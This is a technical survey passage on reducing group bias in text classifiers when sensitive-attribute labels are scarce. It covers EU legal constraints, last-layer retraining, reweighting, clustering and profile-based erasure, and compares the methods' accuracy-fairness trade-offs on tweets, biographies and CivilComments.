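Rebalancing, adversarial removal and concept erasure all rely on texts labelled with the sensitive attribute. Most text collections lack these labels, and the law can restrict developers from collecting them. Several newer methods therefore use only a small set of texts with these labels, or estimate the groups from the behaviour of an ordinarily trained classifier.

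### Why the labels are missing

Labelling groups is expensive, and only about a quarter of the comments in CivilComments have identity annotations. Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, add that developers may not know in advance which groups to label. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, also list privacy, missing metadata and legal restrictions as obstacles, and point out that an attribute missing from a database can still be present in a model's representations.

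European Union law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation. Gender is not one of them, so gender labels on biographies fall under the ordinary rules for personal data. Labels for race or religion need a special legal basis, and dialect labels used as a proxy for race might too.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gave such a basis only to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as tools that sort job applicants. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. The extension matters for comment filters, which are not normally high-risk. The changes came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The regulation also postponed many obligations for high-risk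 systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

*Article 4a*, as worded on artificialintelligenceact.eu, permits processing sensitive data only if it is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. The organisation must secure the data, control and document access, and keep other parties from seeing it. It must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, and record why it needed the data. The article does not require anyone to look for bias.

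These conditions affect the choice of remedy. If a method without group labels worked as well as one with them, a developer would struggle to argue that the labels were strictly necessary. Because of the deletion rule, a developer who retrains a classifier a year later may also have to collect the labels again.

### Retraining only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting, which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson published in 2023, needs group labels for only a small set of texts.

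1. Train the whole classifier in the ordinary way on the full training set, without group labels.
2. Freeze the encoder and discard the final layer.
3. Take texts that the encoder did not train on and whose groups are known. Downsample them until every combination of label and attribute is equally common.
4. Turn these texts into vectors with the frozen encoder and fit a new final layer to them by logistic regression.

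In the normal-distribution example, suppose the encoder turns each tweet into its content x and a number a, which is +1 for AAE and −1 for SAE. After ordinary training on the 80/20 mix, the final layer computes the log-odds of "happy" as 2x + 1.39a. A new final layer fitted on balanced tweets computes 2x and correctly labels 84% of the tweets in every cell. Refitting works only if the encoder has already learned x. Hill and colleagues note that there is still no substantial theory of why a model should learn the useful features along with the shortcut in ordinary training.

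For CivilComments, Hill and colleagues retrain on half of the validation set, about 22,600 comments. Downsampling to the smallest cell would leave about 4,200 comments. Group DRO, which puts more weight on whichever cell is performing worst, needs far more labels, because each of the 269,000 training comments must have a group label.

### Why retraining helps

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar reported in 2023 that retraining could raise worst-group accuracy even when the held-out texts had the same group imbalance as the training set, a gain they called a "free lunch". Hill and colleagues, including two of those three researchers, tested two explanations for it.

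The first was neural collapse, in which long training moves the vectors of all examples with the same label towards their average. The largest groups dominate that average, so the final layer would favour them. Held-out examples do not collapse this way, so a new layer fitted on them might find a boundary with a wider margin that treats the groups more evenly.

Hill and colleagues' measurements contradicted this explanation. They tracked how widely the vectors spread within each label, relative to the distances between labels. This ratio fell early in training and then stayed roughly constant, even after more than three times the usual number of steps. It was similar for held-out examples. The retrained layer still had not reached the widest-margin boundary after ten times the usual number of steps. On CivilComments, a group's smallest margin had almost no correlation with its test accuracy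 (−0.14 to 0.06). The correlations come from only three training runs, so the lack of collapse is the stronger evidence.

Group balance explained the results much better. Hill and colleagues kept the amount of data constant and varied the small groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the large ones, separately in the training and held-out sets. Retraining clearly beat ordinary training only when the held-out set was more balanced than the training set. On CivilComments, the retrained classifier did about as well on its worst group as a classifier trained from the start on data with the same balance, and the two scores had a correlation above 0.99. The correlation was weaker on celebrity photographs, as low as 0.35 in one setting.

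The "free lunch" in the 2023 experiments therefore came from the way they balanced the classes and the data they used for retraining. They balanced the classes by upsampling, which can damage a classifier on CivilComments and on the celebrity photographs, and retraining could repair that damage. For the bird photographs, they retrained on validation data, which is more balanced than the training data. When Hill and colleagues used no balancing, retraining did not clearly beat ordinary training on any of four benchmarks.

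Balancing the classes needs no group labels, but it can also make the groups more even. In CivilComments, the largest of the four combinations of label and identity has 11.6 times as many comments as the smallest. When both labels count equally, the largest has only 1.6 times the weight of the smallest. The association between identity and toxicity does not change, because class balancing removes the prior from the log-odds but leaves the attribute term. Much of the improvement in worst-group accuracy on this dataset may therefore have little to do with that association. On Moji, where the labels are already equally common, class balancing would change nothing.

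Retraining with balanced classes matched the worst-group accuracy of the best class-balanced classifier, even when the first classifier came from a balancing method that worked badly. Balancing the groups explicitly still did better than balancing the classes. Hill and colleagues expect deep feature reweighting to set the upper limit for retraining methods without group labels.

### Guessing the groups from the first classifier

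Just Train Twice (Liu, Haghgoo and others, 2021) trains one classifier, collects the training texts it gets wrong, and trains a second classifier with extra weight on those texts. The idea is that a classifier that relies on the attribute makes most of its mistakes on texts that don't match the usual pairing of label and attribute.

Mistakes identify groups imperfectly. In the 1,000-tweet example, the best classifier for the skewed mix misclassifies about 38 of the 100 happy SAE tweets and 18 of the 400 happy AAE tweets. Each mistake would have to count about 16 times for the two dialects to have equal weight among the happy tweets. About 90% of the weight of the happy SAE tweets would then come from those that show happiness least clearly, which would distort what the second classifier learns about content. Wrongly labelled texts also tend to be among the mistakes, and the extra weight increases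 their influence.

The first classifier may also make too few mistakes for the reweighted training to converge. Ravuru and Srivastava left Just Train Twice out of their CivilComments trial for this reason, since BERT's error rate was only about 3%.

Automatic feature reweighting, which Qiu, Potapczynski and others published in 2023, uses the first classifier's confidence and retrains only the last layer. Each held-out text has a weight proportional to

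β(y) × exp(−γp),

where p is the probability that the first classifier gave to the correct label, β(y) is one divided by the number of held-out texts with that label, and γ sets how strongly the weights favour difficult texts. In the worked example, a happy tweet with content x = 0.3 has p = 0.88 if it is in AAE and 0.31 if it is in SAE. With γ = 4, the SAE tweet counts about ten times as much. With γ = 0, only the class sizes matter. Hill and colleagues attribute the method's success to these weights, which make the groups more even without identifying them.

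Ghaznavi and colleagues select texts instead of weighting them. For each label, they retrain on the k texts with the highest loss and the k with the lowest. With k = 50, this would select about 65 AAE tweets and 35 SAE tweets from the 500 happy tweets in the example, which is closer to balance than the original 400 and 100.

#### Clustering

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, calculate the average vector for each label, then split each label's examples into those closest to their own label's average and those closer to another's. If dialect dominates the vectors, a happy SAE tweet lies closer to the average sad tweet than to the average happy tweet, because most sad tweets are in SAE. They weight the two parts of each label equally to estimate where the label's average would be without the skew. They then rescale and shift each number in the vectors to bring the examples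 closer to that estimate, and fit a new classifier.

The proof that this separates the groups correctly requires

B² > 1 / (2ρ − 1),

where ρ is the share of examples that fit the pattern and B is the strength of the attribute signal relative to the content signal. With an 80/20 skew, B must exceed 1.29. With a 60/40 skew, which is about as strong as the link between identity mentions and toxicity in CivilComments, it must exceed 2.24. The proof also assumes that content never misleads. In practice, a happy tweet with gloomy wording could lie near the sad average in either dialect. Li and colleagues report an average gain of about 20% in worst-group accuracy over ordinary training, across image and text tasks.

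### Rules in place of group labels

The rules that UNMASK generates to describe cues can also sort the whole training set into groups without human labellers. For each confirmed cue in CivilComments, Ravuru and Srivastava form four groups, toxic and non-toxic comments with and without the cue, and cut them to equal size. They then pool these groups across all the cues and retrain the last layer. Their full run on MultiNLI, including the edits that test each cue, cost less than $10 in language-model fees.

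The table compares this remedy with others that use the same cues, by worst-group accuracy on CivilComments averaged over three runs. The groups are the 16 combinations of eight identities and two labels.

| Method | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.0% | 55.7% |
| Last layer retrained on rule-based groups | 71.8% | 72.1% |
| Whole model fine-tuned on rule-based groups | 67.0% | 71.8% |
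| Penalty on group differences (SCER) | 67.1% | 67.6% |
| Product of experts | 66.0% | 64.9% |
| Erasing the cues with LEACE | 65.4% | 64.6% |

*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces SCER, which discourages the final layer from using the average difference between groups with the same label and encourages it to use the average difference between labels within a group. SCER normally needs group labels, but here the groups are defined by whether any of the cues occurs. Product of experts combines the main model with a small model that is given only the cues, so that the main model gains little from learning them again.

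#### The comparison with hand-labelled groups

Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that their rules match hand-labelled groups by comparing their result with the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues reported for deep feature reweighting with human labels. But Hill and colleagues note that Kirichenko and colleagues used the merged version of the benchmark, which has four cells instead of 16. The worst of many narrow groups will often score lower than the worst of a few broad ones. However, the 16 cells leave out comments that mention none of the identities, and those comments include the smallest of the four merged cells. It is therefore unclear which test is harder, and a fair comparison would score both methods on the same cells.

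Some of the gain over ordinary training probably comes from balancing the classes, since the rule-based groups contain equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments. A simpler search, based on how often single words occur with each label, found ten cues for toxicity, all of them insults, and covered none of the eight identities. Retraining BERT's last layer on groups based on those words still raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 64.8%, though with a standard deviation of 6.9 points. Single-word cues that passed UNMASK's statistical filter gave 68.2%. UNMASK gained a further 3.6 points, which is a better estimate of what its more complex rules add. Average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

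With product of experts, the single-word cues scored 69.3% and UNMASK's rules scored 66.0%. With UNMASK's rules, the classifier was more accurate on non-toxic comments and less accurate on toxic comments for all eight identities. Ravuru and Srivastava think the rules suppressed the association more strongly, so that the classifier raised fewer false alarms about comments that mention a group but missed more abuse aimed at it.

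Retraining the last layer did not work everywhere. On MultiNLI, it lowered BERT's accuracy by 3.4 points without making it more robust. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that a new final layer cannot correct for sentence patterns spread across three labels if the encoder stays frozen.

### Erasing attributes by means of profile text

Shao and colleagues replace attribute labels with what people write about themselves. They use Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where many users post a short "About Me" text. Given a question and an answer, the classifier predicts whether the answer received a high score. The prediction should not depend on attributes such as the writer's gender, country and reputation on the site.

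H-SAL encodes each answer as a vector x and its writer's profile as a vector h. It multiplies each number in x by each number in h and averages the products over all examples to measure how the two vary together. It then uses singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, to find the directions in the answer vectors that vary most with the profiles, and deletes the strongest k. An earlier method, SAL, did the same with attribute labels in place of profiles.

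Profiles yield many directions to delete, whereas a yes-or-no attribute yields only one or two, so a single pass with profiles can cover several attributes. Developers can choose k, the number of directions to delete, without attribute labels. They can look for a sharp drop in the strength of the directions, or delete directions until accuracy on the main task falls by an agreed amount.

H-SAL relies on the profile and the answer revealing the same things about the writer. If profiles mention jobs but the answers reveal nationality, it may delete the wrong information. Shao and colleagues prove a lower bound on the correlation between answers and profiles, given how strongly each correlates with the attribute. If both correlations are 0.8 and the relevant directions in the profile vectors coincide, the correlation between answers and profiles is at least 0.28. If both are 0.7, the bound is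 zero, so a positive correlation isn't guaranteed.

Shao and colleagues found that profile text was useful in many of the settings they tested. In some, it reduced the differences between groups more than erasure with explicit labels did, though possibly with lower accuracy on the main task. The comparison is hard to interpret because H-SAL can delete more directions, which may reduce group differences by removing more information, and because the explicit labels are rough. The researchers inferred gender by matching display names against lists of baby names from England and Wales. No user appears in both the training and the test data, so the results cannot come from memorising the habits of particular people.

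Profiles are also personal data. Some mention the writer's religion or health, so using them instead of labels may not avoid the legal restrictions. Many commenters on news sites have no profile.

### Labels for tuning and testing

Methods that need no group labels for training often need them for choosing settings. In Just Train Twice, the developer must choose how much extra weight to give the mistakes, and automatic feature reweighting requires a value for γ. Ghaznavi and colleagues point out that the developers of automatic feature reweighting chose γ using validation texts with group labels. A developer who has such labels could use them to retrain the last layer directly.

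Ghaznavi and colleagues propose a way to tune without group labels. They use the first classifier's predictions to divide half of the validation data into two "environments" that differ as much as possible in how the predictions relate to the labels. They then divide each environment by label and choose the settings that give the highest accuracy in the part where accuracy is lowest. On datasets with spurious correlations, the minority group's share of the examples with a given label differed between the two environments by 28.7 percentage points on average. They highlight image benchmarks for this version, which uses no group labels at all. For CivilComments and MultiNLI, they emphasise a version that uses group labels for tuning.

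Group labels for the wrong attribute can hurt. Ghaznavi and colleagues built an image dataset with two shortcuts, colour and style, and provided group labels only for style. Methods that used less group information were better at reducing reliance on both shortcuts. A moderation team that balances its data by religion could likewise miss an association between labels and dialect.

All the guessing methods assume that the first classifier relies on the attribute strongly enough to reveal the groups through its errors, confidence or vectors. Developers cannot check this, or measure the remaining gap, without some test texts with group labels. Measuring the gap with a standard error of 2 points takes about 1,050 texts per group for each label, so testing all 28 occupations would take about 59,000 biographies.

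## Head-to-head comparisons of the methods

Most trials so far tested one family of methods at a time, each with its own encoder, texts and tuning. Fewer compared several families on the same data, and their results are hard to interpret because one method often has the highest accuracy while another has the smallest gap between groups. Most methods have a setting that trades accuracy for a smaller gap, such as the weight of the adversary or the number of directions that iterative nullspace projection (INLP) deletes. Each method therefore yields a range of classifiers, and the result of a comparison depends on which ones the researchers pick.

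### Trade-off curves and the distance to the optimum

Researchers can plot each setting of a method as a point, with accuracy on one axis and fairness, meaning one minus the gap, on the other. The trade-off curve joins the points that no other setting beats on both measures. One method is clearly better than another if its curve lies above the other's along its whole length, but the curves often cross.

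In *Balancing out Bias*, Han and colleagues combine accuracy and fairness into one number, the distance to the optimum (DTO). They divide each classifier's accuracy and fairness by the best values that any method in the comparison reached, then measure how far the result lies from the point (1, 1). For example, a classifier trained with three diverse adversaries on the Moji tweets had 74.5% accuracy and a gap of 18.5 points, so its fairness was 81.5%. The best accuracy in the comparison was 74.9% and the best fairness was 92.9%, from two different methods. The distance is

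√((1 − 74.5/74.9)² + (1 − 81.5/92.9)²) = √(0.005² + 0.123²) = 0.123.

A smaller distance is better, and here nearly all of it comes from the gap.

Adding a method to a comparison can change how the others rank, because the optimum depends on which methods are included. On Bias in Bios, when the comparison covers only balancing objectives, the distance to the optimum is 0.089 for reweighting to balance the genders overall and 0.092 for joint balance. In the larger comparison, which includes combinations with INLP, their distances are 0.106 and 0.095.

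In later papers, Han and colleagues avoid this by measuring the distance to 100% accuracy and 100% fairness. They prove that if two classifiers are equally far from the point that combines perfect fairness with the best accuracy achieved, moving the target to 100% accuracy favours the more accurate one.

### Rebalancing, adversaries and erasure on the same texts

The table gives the main results from *Balancing out Bias*. Within each dataset, all the methods used the same frozen encoder. Training time is shown as a multiple of the time ordinary training took, which was 35 seconds on the tweets and 16 minutes on the biographies.

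| Method | Tweets: accuracy / gap | Tweets: DTO | Tweets: time | Biographies: accuracy / gap | Biographies: DTO | Biographies: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.6% / 31.0 | 0.261 | 1 | 82.3% / 16.0 | 0.110 | 1 |
| INLP | 68.5% / 33.8 | 0.300 | 14 | 70.5% / 6.7 | 0.145 | 6.3 |
| One adversary | 74.3% / 22.2 | 0.163 | 36 | 81.1% / 12.7 | 0.077 | 1.3 |
| Three diverse adversaries | 74.5% / 18.5 | 0.123 | 109 | 81.1% / 12.6 | 0.076 | 2.4 |
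| Reweighting | 74.0% / 21.5 | 0.155 | 1 | 74.7% / 7.4 | 0.095 | 1 |
| Downsampling | 71.9% / 23.2 | 0.178 | 0.5 | 79.4% / 9.7 | 0.057 | 0.3 |

On the tweets, the diverse adversaries came closest to the optimum, but training them took about an hour. The adversaries made 60 passes through the data for each pass of the main classifier. Reweighting did slightly better than a single adversary in a thirty-sixth of the time. On the biographies, downsampling came closest to the optimum and was the fastest method. INLP had the smallest gap but lost nearly 12 points of accuracy.

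Han and colleagues' main results table has a single row for rebalancing, which reports reweighting on the tweets and downsampling on the biographies. Neither method beat the adversarial methods on both datasets, since reweighting did worse than them on the biographies and downsampling did worse on the tweets.

The gated network, which requires each tweet's dialect label, has the smallest distance on the tweets, 0.019. After ordinary training, its developers adjusted how much each dialect's encoder contributes to a prediction. The setting they selected relies mainly on the encoder for the other dialect and reduced the gap from 65.2 points to 7.1.

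Han and colleagues also combined the families and concluded that the combinations clearly beat the methods used separately. Their table supports this only in part. Adding reweighting to INLP cut the distance on the tweets from 0.300 to 0.099, also better than reweighting alone. On the biographies, diverse adversaries with downsampling scored 0.059, no better than downsampling alone.

### How the tuning rule picks the winner

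A single distance describes each method at only one setting, which someone has to choose. In *Fair Enough*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023) tested how much that choice matters. They compared four methods on the biographies, with four groups defined by gender and economic status. For each method, they used seven different rules to choose the setting on the development set. The table gives the resulting test-set distances from perfect accuracy and fairness, in percentage points. The label-aware adversary is the one with shared and label-specific parts.

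| Rule for choosing the setting | INLP | One adversary | Diverse adversaries | Label-aware adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest distance | 41.9 | 39.0 | 37.9 | 36.9 |
| Highest accuracy | 41.9 | 44.6 | 44.7 | 45.4 |
| Highest accuracy, fairness up at least 5 points | 52.6 | 43.3 | 41.0 | 39.5 |
| Highest accuracy, fairness up at least 10 points | 52.6 | 41.8 | 40.5 | 39.0 |
| Highest fairness | 70.2 | 49.4 | 39.9 | 62.1 |
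| Highest fairness, accuracy down at most 5 points | 41.9 | 41.2 | 40.4 | 43.8 |
| Highest fairness, accuracy down at most 10 points | 41.9 | 41.2 | 41.9 | 42.8 |

Each of the four methods does best under at least one rule for choosing a classifier. The label-aware adversary does best under three rules, but under "highest fairness" it is far behind the diverse adversaries. The INLP classifier chosen by that rule has 100% fairness and 29.8% accuracy. About 30% of the biographies belong to professors, so this classifier almost certainly predicts "professor" for every biography.

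Some of these wins are also too small to trust. Under the smallest-distance rule, the label-aware adversary leads the diverse adversaries by 1.0, but its standard deviation across runs was 4.9 points for accuracy and 7.7 for fairness.

Han and colleagues propose comparing whole trade-off curves by the area under them, which needs no rule for choosing a setting. On this measure, diverse adversaries score 44.5, the label-aware adversary 44.0, a single adversary 43.6 and INLP 39.8. The area includes settings that nobody would use, such as the all-professor classifier, so they also offer a partial version restricted to acceptable accuracy or fairness. Both versions give equal weight to a point of accuracy and a point of fairness, which might not suit a hospital or a recruiter.

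Kher and colleagues make that value judgement explicit by scoring 16 language models at 29 weights on fairness. At some of those weights, the model with the smallest gap scores best, though it classified only 29% of the biographies correctly.

A gap between groups can also shrink because a classifier performs worse for every group. In *Fair Enough*, Han and colleagues compare two versions of the same classifier, saved after five and nine passes through the training data. The earlier version had smaller gaps by gender and economic status in recognising paralegals, but it recognised them much less often in all four groups. They recommend publishing a confusion matrix for each group, which counts how often each true label received each predicted one. For 28 occupations and four groups, the matrices contain 3,136 numbers, from which a reader can calculate most of the common measures.

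### Rankings when the training mix changes

In *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, Han and colleagues tested whether the ranking of eight methods changes with the mix of training data. They tuned each method for the smallest distance on the development set and kept the test set fixed.

| Task and training mix | Best methods | Weak methods |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets, equal classes, varying skew | Nearly all the corrective methods, at similar levels | INLP |
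| Tweets, no skew, varying class ratio | Reweighting, global penalty | Most others lose accuracy |
| Tweets, 90% happy, varying skew | Reweighting, global penalty | INLP, adversaries, FairBatch, penalty within labels |
| Tweets, 90/10 skew, varying class ratio | Reweighting, global penalty | Most others lose accuracy |
| Biographies, varying class ratio and skew together | Global penalty | FairBatch, which failed to run on the most extreme mixes |
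| Biographies, varying skew only | One adversary, diverse adversaries | Downsampling |
| Facebook posts, positivity score | INLP | Reweighting |

The global penalty, which works across all cells, corrects for both class imbalance and skew, as does reweighting to joint balance. This is why these two methods were the steadiest on tweets with uneven classes. When only the skew varied in the biographies, correcting for class imbalance was a disadvantage, and the global penalty did worse than the penalty that compares groups only within each label.

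Han and colleagues attribute each family's strengths to the information it uses. Rebalancing is simple and works with any classifier, but it works poorly when cells are tiny or empty. Methods that compare losses during training adapt as the classifier changes, but they also need texts in every cell. They become harder to optimise as the number of labels grows.

Plain adversaries and INLP ignore the target label, so classifying 28 occupations is no harder for them than classifying two moods. It also means they cannot aim at equal true positive rates within each label, and Han and colleagues attribute their weaker results on the tweets to this. That explanation fits the results on the mixes with uneven classes better than those on the standard mix, which has an 80/20 skew and equal classes. On the standard mix, diverse adversaries had the smallest distance, 26.3, but every method except ordinary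 training and INLP was between 26.3 and 27.8.

The Facebook task was to predict how positive 2,883 posts were on a scale from 1 to 9. INLP raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.63 to 0.70 and fairness from 85.2% to 88.5%, where fairness depends on the difference in correlation between men's and women's posts. Han and colleagues suggest that a linear method suits such a small dataset, while the deeper ones overfit. The ranking was less clear when the task was to predict the same posts' emotional arousal, where INLP had the largest difference in correlation between men and women but the smallest difference in average error.

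#### The same methods in two papers

The two comparisons used the same encoder and the same test tweets, yet they give very different figures for the same methods.

| Method | Gap in *Balancing out Bias* | Gap in *Systematic Evaluation* |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 31.0 | 39.2 |
| INLP | 33.8 | 18.0 |
| One adversary | 22.2 | 9.6 |
| Diverse adversaries | 18.5 | 10.1 |
| Reweighting | 21.5 | 13.8 |

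INLP appears to widen the gap in the earlier paper but halves it in the later one. Han and colleagues acknowledge in the earlier paper that INLP and the diverse adversaries improve with a larger tuning budget. The later paper still tuned the methods unequally, trying 60 strengths for the adversary, 40 for FairBatch and for each penalty, and none for reweighting and downsampling, which have no such setting. Differences of a few points between methods in any one table are therefore weak evidence, but nearly every corrective method outperforms ordinary training on skewed tweets in both papers.

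### Language models, prompts and fine-tuning

Newer comparisons test whether a language model with a well-written prompt can replace these methods. In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, the study of records on income, reoffending and credit, Li and colleagues compared eight classical remedies with eight ways of choosing the examples in a prompt for GPT-4o-mini. On average, the classical methods had 60% smaller differences in true positive rates and 11% higher accuracy. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-5 or any of three other more capable models did not change the result on the income data.

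They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B on the full training set. This roughly halved the differences in true positive rates compared with prompting and brought the models level with the classical methods. In 18 fairness comparisons, fine-tuning was never significantly better than the classical methods. Changing the training records to weaken their link with the sensitive attribute before fine-tuning reduced these differences by about 40% compared with fine-tuning on the original records, while accuracy fell by about 2%. Changing the training data therefore still helps when the classifier is a language model. But these records have a few clearly named fields, which favours small classical models, and the result may not extend to free text.

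On biographies, Lin and colleagues found that prefix prompting, which adds instructions to the prompt, left Llama-3.1's root mean square gap almost unchanged, at 28.9 points against 28.5 without any remedy. The best of four existing remedies reduced the gap to 25.9. Their own method, which leaves the prompt unchanged, did better than all four.

*Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (2024) gives a reason to expect weak results from prompts. A fairness gap is measured over many decisions, but the model receives the instruction with one comment at a time. A prompt also has no setting that trades accuracy for fairness, so a developer who wants a slightly smaller gap can only try another wording.

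*Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (Xian, Wan and Zhao, 2025) presents a way to apply the older algorithms to models whose internals are inaccessible. The procedure has three steps for a biography.

1. Ask the language model which occupation the person has and, separately, which gender, and record the probabilities it gives to the possible answers.
2. Recalibrate these probabilities on labelled examples, because the model's own expectations may not match the dataset.
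3. Train a small classifier on the recalibrated probabilities with an algorithm that limits the gap between groups.

In theory, the best fair classifier needs only accurate probabilities for the label and the group. With few training examples, Xian and colleagues got better combinations of accuracy and fairness by using such probabilities than by training on the vectors of open models. They tested Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and GPT-4o on five datasets, including Bias in Bios and CivilComments.

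None of these studies repeats the earlier comparison of rebalancing, adversarial training and erasure with a language model as the classifier. They do suggest that methods using labelled examples are still more dependable than instructing the model.

#### When the best prompt wins by luck

Developers can also let software search for prompts and keep the one that does best for the worst-served group. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, measured how much of the gain is real. On CivilComments, they compared 36 prompts with the original by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on toxic and on non-toxic comments. The best prompt raised the lowest score among eight identities by 1.9 percentage points, less than the 2.7 points that chance alone would produce on average if none of the 36 were truly better.

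The lowest score can also understate a gain. On toxic comments in six languages, one prompt raised accuracy for Amharic, initially the worst language, by 6.1 points. German accuracy fell slightly and became the new minimum, so the reported gain was only 2.4 points. Across the benchmarks, four optimised prompts significantly helped the initially worst group on Gemma 3 12B, but none did on GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-235B, so a ranking of prompts on one model is a poor guide for another. The same caution applies to worst-group accuracy in older tables, although most of those methods have effects far larger than 2 points.

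### What the comparisons leave out

Most of the evidence comes from two English datasets with attributes reduced to two values, although age is a number and gender is not always binary. These rankings also provide almost no evidence of how well a method works when groups overlap, as they do in CivilComments. Tang and colleagues still test the text version of their 2026 method on Bias in Bios with a frozen BERT encoder.

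Freezing the encoder limits what a comparison can detect, because an adversary can then reshape only the last few layers, and rebalancing changes only how those layers use the encoder's vectors. When Steed and colleagues fine-tuned all of RoBERTa, rebalancing hardly altered the pattern of gaps between occupations. With full fine-tuning, the adversaries and the erasure methods might swap ranks with rebalancing, but the rankings above cannot show whether they would.

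The comparisons on text also largely omit methods that adjust a finished classifier's predictions, which Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016. In Li and colleagues' study of records, one such adjustment produced some of the smallest differences in true positive rates but lowered accuracy on the reoffending data by about 4 points.

A ranking of methods by one fairness measure may not hold for another. Han and colleagues defend their focus on true positive rates by citing earlier work in which results under different criteria were highly correlated. But in Li and colleagues' results on income, adversarial training cut the difference between men and women in the rate of favourable predictions from 0.18 to 0.05 and raised the difference in true positive rates from 0.10 to 0.22.

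As in the rebalancing trials, the makeup of the test set partly explains why remedies seem to leave accuracy unchanged on the tweets, whose test set is balanced, but reduce it substantially on the biographies, whose test set keeps the training skew. Reporting accuracy on both a balanced mix and the natural one would show how much of the drop comes from the test set and how much from a worse classifier.
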